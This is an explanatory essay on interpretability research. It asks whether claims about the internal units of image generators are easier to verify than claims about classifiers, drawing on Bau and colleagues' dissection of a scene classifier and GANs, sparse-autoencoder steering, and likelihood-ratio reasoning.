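# Is It Easier to Verify Interpretations of Generative Models Than of Classifiers?

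## What it takes to check a claim about a network's insides

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network uses a series of layers of arithmetic to turn input numbers into an answer. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the answers are good, so no person designs the steps the network follows. Researchers who study those steps make claims such as "this part of the network represents trees", and then have to show that the claims are true.

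The usual way to test a claim about part of a network is to change that part while the network runs and see how the output changes. The output may be a label, a picture or a passage of text. A picture seems to make checking easier, because anyone can see whether, for example, the trees have disappeared. How much it helps depends on exactly what the researcher claimed and on what else could have produced the same picture.

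### Classifiers, generators and language models

A classifier, or discriminative model, takes an input such as a photograph and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that scores photographs against 365 kinds of place, such as "ski resort" and "bedroom".

A generator produces data, such as images, text or protein sequences. The same researchers also studied one that turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design. Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt.

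A language model is both a classifier and a generative model. At each step, it takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, like a classifier with a very long list of labels. A program then picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to generate a passage. An experimenter can therefore check a claim about the model against the scores at one step or against the resulting passage. The two checks can disagree, because a small shift in the scores may change no words at all, or it may change one early word and with it everything that follows.

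### Units, features and ways to change them

A unit is one channel or neuron in a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. For example, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier is most active where a photograph shows an aeroplane, although none of the 365 labels is for aeroplanes.

Many units respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming code, and describes a common explanation called superposition. A network has to represent more things than it has units, but any one input involves only a few of them, so the network can store them as overlapping directions with only a little interference. Each direction is a fixed weighting of the units in a layer, and a feature is a direction that a researcher proposes as the representation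 of one thing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Google's language model Gemma 2 that points towards the tokens "hair", "Hair" and "hairs".

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector a, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of directions, one for each entry that is not zero. In a common version, training minimises

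‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. The autoencoders that Arad and colleagues used have a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, though, and quite different dictionaries can do about equally well on it, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out. A feature with a name attached is a proposal that still needs a test.

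Researchers usually test a claim about a network's insides with an intervention, in which they set an internal activation to a chosen value and let the rest of the network run as usual. Ablation sets a unit or feature to zero. For example, a researcher can switch off the units that track trees in a scene generator and check whether the trees disappear. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature to change what the model generates. When Arad and colleagues moderately strengthened a hair feature in Gemma 2, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess".

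### Four claims that sound alike

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a small task for testing explanations of a language model, in which the model has to complete "The year after Y is", where Y is a year. A researcher who claims to have found the "year neuron" behind this ability could mean any of four things.

- A *meaning claim*: the neuron stands for years. It is active on years and on nothing else.
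- A *use claim*: the network relies on the neuron when it completes "The year after 2023 is".
- A *location claim*: the ability to name the next year sits in this neuron and not elsewhere.
- A *pathway claim*: the answer comes about through a stated chain of steps. The token "2023" activates the neuron, say, and the neuron raises the score of "2024" by way of one particular unit in a later layer.

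Now she sets the neuron to zero and the model stops getting the answer right. That supports the use claim. It doesn't support the meaning claim, since the neuron might be active on every number, or on the word "after". It doesn't support the location claim either, because twenty other neurons might be just as indispensable. Nor does it support the pathway claim, because it shows that something downstream depended on the neuron but not what.

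Huang and colleagues audited a project in which GPT-4 had written explanations for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 explanations from those that GPT-4's own scoring rated best, and found that these did poorly as claims about meaning and worse as claims about use. The neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the strings on which the neurons were active. To test use, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, to see whether the output would change to match that prompt. They found little or no effect.

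Arad and colleagues scored each feature separately on the two claims. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among the tokens it points towards. The output score measures how much more probable those tokens become when the feature is turned up. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and scores 0.82 on input, but only 0.000005 on output. The hair feature scores zero on input and 0.81 on output, so anyone who named it from the text that activates it would probably have missed what it does. When the "primary" feature was turned up very high, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". So the network may well use this feature to record that it has just been given the word "primary", rather than to make itself write that word.

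Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They blame unsettled vocabulary, such as the verb "encodes", more than unreliable findings. The figure comes from a pilot study and depends on how the annotators translated such verbs into causal terms, so it is more useful as a warning than as an error rate.

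### Activating examples and what an intervention adds

The quickest way to name a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most and find what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, and in a collection of novels, they described people pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear name, but that name would have depended on the collection.

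The researchers then asked two annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most activated a neuron, 27 of 33 sets chosen the same way for a random direction in the activations, and 4 of 29 sets of sentences drawn at random. The patterns are real, but almost any direction has them, partly because BERT places similar sentences close together.

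More varied data solves part of this problem. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. A neuron that is active on doctors is then also active on men, and more examples from that text can't show which of the two it represents. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could distinguish them.

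However, better examples still do not show whether the network uses what an activation represents. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because both depend on air pressure. An activation may likewise track an output perfectly because both depend on something earlier in the network. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ask whether an image generator's internal variables for doors and trees cause those objects or merely correlate with them. Observation estimates P(y | h), the probability of output y among cases where the activation happened to be h. An intervention estimates P(y | do(h)), the probability of y when the experimenter sets the activation to h. Because the experimenter chose the value, nothing earlier in the network can account for the difference it makes.

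Even a successful intervention supports only limited conclusions. Ablation tests whether a part is necessary and steering tests whether it is sufficient, but only for the inputs used in the test. An ablation that doesn't change the output is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that networks often contain several pathways to the same result, so one can make up for the loss of another. An intervention can also push activations to values the network never reaches in normal operation, and the result may then reveal little about how the network normally works.

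### What a rich output adds

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found features in the image generator Stable Diffusion that were active where apples would later appear. They gave the model the prompt "An apple in a basket", which leaves open where the apple should go. They then turned up the apple features in the bottom-right quarter of the image and suppressed them everywhere else. In the finished picture, all the apples were in that quarter.

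This is the strongest case for interpretations of generators being easier to verify. The claim led to a prediction about which object would change and where, and it is hard to think of another explanation for the apples ending up in that corner. By contrast, many explanations would account for a drop in accuracy when an experimenter ablates units in a classifier.

The likelihood ratio makes the difference exact:

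likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if a rival is true)

The odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher claims that twenty units in a network represent trees and that the network uses them for that purpose. The rival explanation is that the units carry general-purpose information, so removing them damages whatever the network is doing. Suppose first that the network is a classifier. The researcher ablates the units and accuracy drops. This result has a probability of 0.9 if her claim is true and 0.6 if the rival explanation is. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds should now be 60 percent confident in the claim.

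Suppose instead that the network is a generator and she predicts that the trees will vanish and the buildings will stay intact. This outcome has probability 0.8 if her interpretation is right, a little lower than before, because a specific prediction can go wrong in more ways. If the rival explanation is right, the probability is 0.05, since general damage would hardly ever remove the trees and spare everything else. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the same reader goes from even odds to 94 percent.

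That assumes she said beforehand what she was looking for. Suppose she did not, and the person viewing the pictures would have accepted any of ten independent changes as confirmation, such as no trees, bare trees, smaller trees, or a lawn where the trees had been. If each has probability 0.05 under the rival, the chance that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The ratio falls from 16 to 2, so the reader should now be only about 67 percent confident, even though the picture is the same. (Strictly, the top of the fraction also rises, to about 0.87, because the other nine changes can occur when the claim is true. That makes the ratio 2.2.) The richness that allows a precise prediction about an output also makes it easier to find something that seems to confirm the claim afterwards.

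For BERT, annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of the sentence sets from neurons and 82 percent of the sets from random directions. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 1, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is almost no evidence that the neuron is special.

The ratio also depends on the rival claim. If the rival to the tree claim is that the units stand for green texture, the trees are nearly as likely to vanish under either claim, so the ratio is again close to 1. A picture with a green car would distinguish the two claims better. If the dispute is about location, and the rival is that some other set of units is just as indispensable to trees, the ablation produces the same picture whichever claim is right.

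The same arithmetic applies to evidence that isn't a picture. A researcher with a classifier can raise the ratio by predicting which of the 365 categories will lose accuracy and which will not. She can also collect more results, since seven independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 17. But independent results are hard to get, because a rival explanation for one drop in accuracy will often explain the next.

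### Questions for any test

The value of an experiment depends largely on four questions. One is which claim it tested, which may differ from the claim in the abstract. Joshi and colleagues describe a standard case, in which researchers show that changing certain components is enough to shift a behaviour, then write that they have found "the mechanism". That wording also implies that the components are necessary and that there is no other route, neither of which the experiment showed.

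Checking a claim also requires something to turn the output into a verdict, such as a human viewer, a segmentation network that labels the pixels of an image, a language model acting as judge, or a laboratory assay. All of them make mistakes. Arad and colleagues scored steered text by counting the feature's own tokens in it. When the hair feature was turned up too far, the model wrote only "hair", which scored very high by that count. They therefore threw out settings with very high counts and weighed the rest against perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Human viewers' mistakes are harder to correct in this way, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists validation that does not depend on researchers' intuition among the field's unsolved problems.

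It also matters whether the researchers fixed the prediction in advance, which was the difference between 16 and 2 in the invented example. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks that researchers set before the analysis. A claim that misses its mark has failed, and its author cannot quietly weaken it to fit the data. Researchers can apply the same discipline to pictures. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) had annotators compare pairs of images by answering a single question with a choice from a closed list, without knowing which image had been altered.

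The last thing to check is the control. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's activations still correlated with whether a review was favourable. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes those correlations, but not effects that are well above chance and yet no larger than the same method finds in a random network. To detect that problem, the researcher has to run the random network too. For an ablation, a simple control is to switch off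 the same number of units at random and see whether the trees remain.

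## The same method on a scene classifier and a scene generator

A 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues applies one method to both a classifier and image generators, which allows a fairly direct comparison of how well a researcher can check an interpretation of each. The classifier is VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. The creators of the Places365 image collection trained it on the collection's 1.8 million photographs of places. It chooses the correct scene label out of 365 for 53.3 percent of new photographs, compared with 0.27 percent for random guessing. The generators are Progressive GANs, one for kitchens and one for the outsides of churches. Some of the formulas and controls for the generators come from the group's earlier paper, *GAN Dissection*.

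### Labelling units by overlap

In a convolutional layer, a unit does the same calculation at every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map and not a single number. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 values. To label a unit, Bau and colleagues stretched its map to the size of the photograph and marked the positions where the activation was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that each unit exceeded it at 1 percent of all positions in all photographs. They then ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, on the same photographs and compared the two regions:

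IoU(u, c) = P(unit u is above its threshold *and* the pixel is labelled c) / P(unit u is above its threshold *or* the pixel is labelled c)

This score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The researchers computed it for 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. They labelled each unit with the concept that scored highest, and their summary of the layer leaves out units whose label scored below 4 percent.

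A score of 4 percent should be judged against the highest possible score, which depends on how much area the concept covers. A unit exceeds its threshold at only 1 percent of positions. If trees cover 10 percent of all pixels, even a unit that exceeds its threshold only inside trees can score at most 0.1. The scores of a tree unit and a lamp unit are therefore hard to compare. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues chose, for each pair of unit and concept, the threshold at which the unit was most informative about the concept. With these thresholds, a table unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 and a sofa unit in a living-room generator scored 0.29.

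Many other scores would be worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of them. In their example, a unit is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". The IoU score also dropped for 94 percent of real units when the researchers deleted half of the correct labels, and for nearly all units when they added as many wrong ones.

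Choosing the best of 1,825 concepts raises the same problem as the dead salmon, because with so many candidates something will fit almost any unit a little. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau's doctoral thesis (2021), reports a control for this on AlexNet, an older classifier. The 256 units of its last convolutional layer matched 72 different concepts with scores above 0.04, and 32 of those concepts were objects. Bau then rotated the layer at random, which mixes the units without losing information. The resulting directions matched only 18 concepts, 5 of them objects. Random directions had looked just as meaningful as neurons in BERT but did not in AlexNet, so the labels do reflect something particular about AlexNet's units.

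### The aeroplane unit

Unit 150 of VGG-16 got the label "aeroplane" with a score of 0.09. Bau and colleagues checked the label on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, including "airliner" and "warplane". A threshold on the unit's peak activation separated photographs of these two kinds from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of aeroplane photographs above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it, so guessing gives 50 percent.

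The photographs and labels in this test both came from elsewhere. The test did not use the segmentation network, so the network's mistakes cannot explain the result.

However, balanced accuracy can be high even when a label is too narrow. Suppose the unit responded to large metal vehicles in general, and these included ten of the 1,000 kinds of object besides aeroplanes. It would be above the threshold for every aeroplane and below it for 99 percent of everything else, so the label "aeroplane" would have a balanced accuracy of 99.5 percent. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, deleting half of the correct labels lowered this kind of score for only 64 percent of units. A balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent also allows for many false alarms. If errors were equally common for photographs with and without aeroplanes, one in seven photographs without an aeroplane would exceed the threshold. Since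 aeroplanes are only two kinds of object in a thousand, about 99 of every 100 photographs above the threshold would show something else. The researchers' plot of the unit's activations shows that it does respond much more strongly to aeroplanes than to other things, but calling it an "aeroplane detector" suggests more precision than they measured.

### Removing units from the classifier

Bau and colleagues tested what the units do for the network by setting them to zero one at a time, without retraining, and measuring how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. The intact network scores 81.4 percent on ski resorts, where guessing would score 50 percent. The four units whose removal lowered this score most had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four together lowered it to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to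 53.5 percent, little better than guessing, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

They also did the reverse, keeping those 20 units and removing the other 492 in the layer. The score for ski resorts was still 77.7 percent, although accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1 percent. Across all scenes, on average, removing a scene's own top 20 units lowered its score to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect of removing them on different photographs, so they did not just pick units that happened to matter in one sample.

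This strongly supports a use claim. The network relies on these 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and within their layer they are nearly enough on their own. But the experiment doesn't show that any of them stands for snow. If the "snow" unit responded to any large, smooth, white surface, removing it would hurt the recognition of ski resorts just as much, because ski resorts are full of such surfaces. The likelihood ratio between "snow" and "white surface" is therefore about 1. The only evidence for the label is how the unit responds to inputs, measured here by the overlap between its map and the regions that the segmentation network labelled as snow.

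The labels suit a ski resort, which is some evidence because they came from a separate measurement. But the researchers found the four units first and then judged that their labels "seem salient to ski resort scenes". Sky, people and fences would probably have seemed salient too.

A classifier with 365 labels can support a sharper test than that. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a single unit from a version of AlexNet that classifies places. The photographs that most activated this unit showed beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When they removed a unit that was active on waterfalls, accuracy fell by 50 points on waterfalls, and it also fell on fountains and hot springs. General damage to the network would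 be unlikely to affect such closely related scenes. Removing the ten most important units for a scene lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random made almost no difference.

Removing a unit made some scenes slightly easier to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found no meaning in these cases and did not show them in detail. A reader would need to know about them, as well as the striking cases, to judge how well a unit's label predicts the effect of removing it.

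Bau and colleagues also tested the classifier with adversarial attacks, which change a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice but make the network label it wrongly. They attacked a photograph of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that mattered most for the true scene and the false one. This supports the use claim without any ablation. It also limits the meaning claim, because the bed unit became more active although the photograph contained no bed.

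In his thesis, Bau calls the evidence from removing a classifier's units "circumstantial", because we can't observe what the network detects without them. He writes that this is why he moved on to generators, and that a generator "is trained to effectively draw what it thinks".

### How the generator makes a picture

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either one of these pictures or a real photograph and estimates which it is. Training makes the discriminator better at telling them apart and the generator better at producing pictures that pass for photographs. The training uses no labels such as "tree". Afterward, researchers can use the generator alone.

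The generators in this study pass 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to make a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The first layers work on a grid of 4 by 4 positions, and the resolution doubles in steps. In the church generator, the researchers changed units in layer 4, whose maps have 8 by 8 positions. Each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished picture.

A unit in a classifier responds to an image that already exists, whereas a unit in the kitchen generator is active before the image is finished. When it is active where a lampshade will appear, its activity is part of the process that draws the lampshade. Bau and colleagues could still use the overlap score by segmenting the finished picture and comparing the result with the unit's earlier map. In layer 5 of the kitchen generator, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts of objects, six matched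 colours and one matched a material.

A match of this kind is still only a correlation. To measure what a set of units contributes, Bau and colleagues defined its average causal effect in *GAN Dissection*:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here x_on is the picture that results when the experimenter sets the units in U to a high value at some location, and x_off is the picture that results when she sets them to zero. The high value is each unit's average activation where the concept appears. s_c marks the pixels at that location that the segmentation network labels as concept c, and E is an average over many random pictures and locations. The researchers also divide the result by the concept's usual share of pixels to compare rare concepts with common ones.

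As a made-up example, suppose trees usually cover 10 percent of the picture, but 18 percent with the units on and 4 percent with them off. The effect is 14 points, or 1.4 after dividing by the usual 10. But units that raised coverage to 24 percent when on and left it at 10 percent when off would also score 1.4, even though the generator can draw just as many trees without them. It is therefore better to look at the two halves of the formula separately.

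There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. *GAN Dissection* gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, starting from its overlap score. It adjusted the weights step by step to increase the causal effect while keeping them small, and took the 20 units with the largest weights. For trees and doors, the 2020 paper just took the 20 units with the highest overlap.

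### Trees that vanish and doors that do not appear

When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 tree units from the church generator, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent over 10,000 random pictures. (The classifier's accuracy is also 53.3 percent, by coincidence.) The trees were fewer and smaller, but the buildings stayed in place and the pictures looked about as realistic as before. The evidence about the buildings consists of example pictures rather than a count like the one for trees.

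This result is more convincing than the ski-resort one, mainly because the label and the effect are both about trees. If the generator uses a set of units to draw trees, then removing those units should make trees disappear. A researcher who labels a classifier unit "snow" has to assume something about how the classifier gets from objects to scenes in order to predict that removing the unit will make ski resorts harder to recognise.

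The altered pictures also show walls and windows where a tree had hidden part of a church, though nobody had asked for these details. This counts against the idea that the units carry only a green, leafy texture, since losing only that would more likely produce bare or oddly coloured trees. Bau compares the result to a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a man loses the brain cells that represent his mother. He can no longer describe her, but he can still talk about the red dress she wore.

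Bau and colleagues also conclude from the walls that the generator had already computed the parts of the building behind the tree, which is a pathway claim. The eleven layers after the one the researchers changed might instead fill in a plausible wall from the surrounding masonry once the activations no longer indicate a tree. The finished picture could be the same in both cases, so deciding between them would require measurements inside the later layers.

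The door experiment worked in the opposite direction, by forcing 20 door units to a high value at each position in 10,000 pictures, one position at a time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. It was nearly impossible to make a door appear in the sky or on trees. Activating the units is therefore not enough to produce a door, because the surroundings matter too. *GAN Dissection* followed the change through the later layers and found that it grew until layer 12. By layer 14, it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky.

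They conclude that the generator has learned a structure that prevents it from drawing a door in the sky. A classifier could not have revealed this so directly. But door units are probably never strongly active in the middle of the sky when the generator runs normally, which would make this an out-of-range intervention. The later layers may actively suppress such a door, or they may never have learned to respond to that combination, and the sky would look the same in both cases.

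### The control with random units

Removing any 20 units might have changed the pictures about as much. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested this for a different set of units, which they suspected of causing visible flaws. In about ten minutes, they looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in a layer and picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious defects.

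They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images as encoded by another network and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance was 43.16 for the original pictures, 27.14 after they removed the 20 suspect units, and 43.17 after they removed 20 random units. People preferred the altered pictures to the originals 72.4 percent of the time when the suspect units were removed, and 49.9 percent of the time when random units were removed.

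The improvement applies to pictures that the faulty units had affected, not to the generator's average output. Still, this is the best-controlled result in either paper. Removing 20 arbitrary units had almost no effect, so general damage can't explain the improvement. The researchers also chose the units by one method and measured the result by another. As a further check, they ranked the units automatically by how unrealistic each unit's most activating pictures were. Ten of the worst 20 were among the 20 they had picked by eye.

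### What stayed in the picture

In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues compared 800 generated pictures with a large window to 800 without one, and a threshold on the unit's activation separated the two groups with 78.2 percent accuracy. But unit 314 was inactive in many pictures with large windows. This rules out the location claim that the ability to draw windows is in this unit alone. The researchers suggest that other units can also produce windows.

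Some objects still appear after a whole set of units is removed. In a generator of conference rooms, removing a set of 20 units eliminated most people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Removing the sets for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some kinds of scene, paintings and other similar-looking objects replaced the windows.

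Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. A conference room needs chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Removing only 20 units may also have been too few. They found 65 units that matched sofas in a living-room generator and 31 that matched tables or parts of tables in a dining-room generator. If a similar number of units draw conference-room chairs, removing 20 would leave many others to draw them. Removing more units could help distinguish the two explanations. If 20 units were simply too few, removing more should eventually leave an otherwise normal conference room without chairs. If the scene requires chairs, the generator might replace them or stop producing a recognisable conference room.

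In these cases the output was easy to see and clearly ruled out the simplest explanation, but it helped much less in choosing between the remaining ones.

### One instrument for choosing and measuring

People can look at a few dozen pictures, but they can't easily count the tree pixels in 10,000. The segmentation network counted them, and its labels had also determined which units to remove. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network. It labels 77 percent of pixels correctly, but its average intersection over union with human labels is only 23.4 percent across 335 kinds of object.

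These two figures differ because a few large things fill most of an image, while the average counts every kind of object equally. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016), a similar network did best on sky, buildings and roads and worst on small things like blankets, trays and glasses. The paper also reports a score of about 42 percent for a network of Xiao and colleagues' design on the 150 categories that cover the most pixels. Trees are common and usually large, so the tree count is probably a good deal more reliable than 23.4 percent suggests, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the label of a unit that supposedly draws trays.

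Systematic mistakes by the segmentation network are more serious than random ones, which would only add noise to the results. Suppose the network labels ivy on a church wall as a tree. The 20 units with the highest "tree" overlap might then include several that draw ivy. When the researchers remove them, the ivy disappears and the "tree" count falls, so the experiment appears to confirm the wrong label. New pictures wouldn't help, because the network would repeat its mistake on them.

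The danger is greater when researchers choose units by optimising the causal effect, as in *GAN Dissection*. That procedure favours anything that changes the segmentation network's count, including changes that confuse it without removing the object. The experiments on the classifier were less exposed to this problem:

| | Ski resorts in the classifier | Trees in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the unit labels | Segmentation network, on photographs | Segmentation network, on generated pictures |
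| How researchers chose the units to remove | By the damage to accuracy on training photographs | By overlap with "tree" in the segmentation |
| What measured the effect | Scene labels that came with the photographs | Segmentation network |
| Effect of removing 20 units | 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing gives 50 | 53.3 percent fewer tree pixels |

In the classifier, a segmentation error could mislabel a unit, but it couldn't lower the accuracy on ski resorts. In the generator, the label and the effect are both about trees, so the prediction was direct, and the same segmentation network could both choose the units and measure the result. A second segmentation network, or people counting trees in a random sample of pictures, could have measured the result independently.

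Segmentation can also fail because a picture is unrealistic. In bedroom pictures from an older generator, the segmentation network labeled badly distorted areas as "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues suggest leaving out units whose most activating pictures are too unrealistic. Ablation can distort pictures too, so it matters that the churches without trees still looked realistic.

### How often people agreed with the labels

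*GAN Dissection* checks its labels against human judgement. For each of 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, five to nine people described in one or two words what they saw in the image regions where the unit was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation method had a confident label for 154 of these units, and 104 of those labels matched the word people used. Most of the others were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". When other people rated the 154 labels, a majority accepted 149 of them (97 percent).

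That is good agreement, but it covers only part of the layer. People did not agree on a word for the other 311 units. The segmentation method had no confident label for 47 of the units they did agree on, sometimes because it lacked the concept. One such unit was active on white bands at the top and bottom of the picture.

The raters also saw only the regions that activated a unit most. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a test like this measures the share of activating images that fit the label, and that score never fell when they added wrong labels. Raters who accepted "sofa" for a unit might equally have accepted "furniture". The five rejected labels show how much the choice of pictures matters. The highlighted regions in one unit's top 20 pictures were mostly sofas, so the raters called it a sofa unit. Across 1,000 pictures, the regions were mostly ceilings, so the segmentation method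 had labelled it a ceiling unit. The raters may well have been wrong to reject that label.

Bau reports a similar check for a version of AlexNet that classifies places. In its last convolutional layer, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels other people had written. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. The procedures for the classifier and the generator were too different for these figures to show which model's units are easier to label.

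### Choosing the input

A researcher studying a classifier can choose its inputs, which may already have labels that people gave them for an unrelated purpose. The ImageNet test of unit 150 used such inputs. So did the original version of the overlap method, in which Bau and his colleagues used more than 60,000 images that people had already labelled, most of them pixel by pixel, and needed no segmentation network. A researcher can also pick inputs that separate rival explanations. If the "snow" unit might really respond to white surfaces, she can show the network photographs of bed sheets, salt flats and dirty snow. Later researchers tested their account of a classifier's curve-detecting units by writing the units by hand.

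The generator's input is a list of 512 random numbers, which nobody has labelled. To find out whether unit 314 responds to windows, Bau and colleagues had to generate pictures and then use a segmentation algorithm to identify the ones with windows. People could have labelled the pictures instead, without knowing what the researchers expected, as annotators later did for the generator FLUX. But they could still label only what the generator produces, and it may never produce the unusual picture, such as a green car in front of a church with no trees, that would distinguish between two explanations.

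In his thesis, Bau describes a partial solution, which is to search for the random numbers that would make a generator reproduce a given photograph. With those numbers, a researcher could in principle test the generator's units on photographs that people have already labelled. The method fails when the generator cannot draw what the photograph shows. The church generator rarely draws people, although many of its training photographs contain them. When Bau had it reconstruct a photograph of a church with a person in front, the person was missing from the result.

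## Checking the units of an image classifier

A researcher who can choose a classifier's input can also draw pictures to test a single unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) relied partly on such drawings to argue that some units in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, detect curves. They measured each unit's activation because "curve" is not one of the classifier's labels, and its final scores would show little about whether a unit responds to curves.

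The units are ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different angle. Calling them curve detectors makes a meaning claim with several parts. The curve itself has to activate the unit, not something that often appears with curves, such as a clock face. The unit also has to respond to curves of many colours, textures and sizes, and to little else. The researchers added a pathway claim about how earlier layers produce the response.

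### Photographs, drawings and rotations

Some of the evidence comes from optimised images, also called feature visualisations. A program starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, makes a small change and repeats. For the ten units, this always produced curves, even when the program also rewarded variety among its images. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says the method separates correlation from causation. Photographs with curves in them may also show clocks and wheels, but everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation.

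However, an optimised image shows only what activates a unit most strongly, and a unit whose optimised image is a perfect curve could still respond to fur at more typical activation levels. The researchers looked at the whole range of responses to photographs for one of the ten, unit 379, which is active in only 11 percent of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves at an opposing angle. Strong activations corresponded to good curves, and weak ones to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values, which the network replaces with zero, corresponded to curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred angle.

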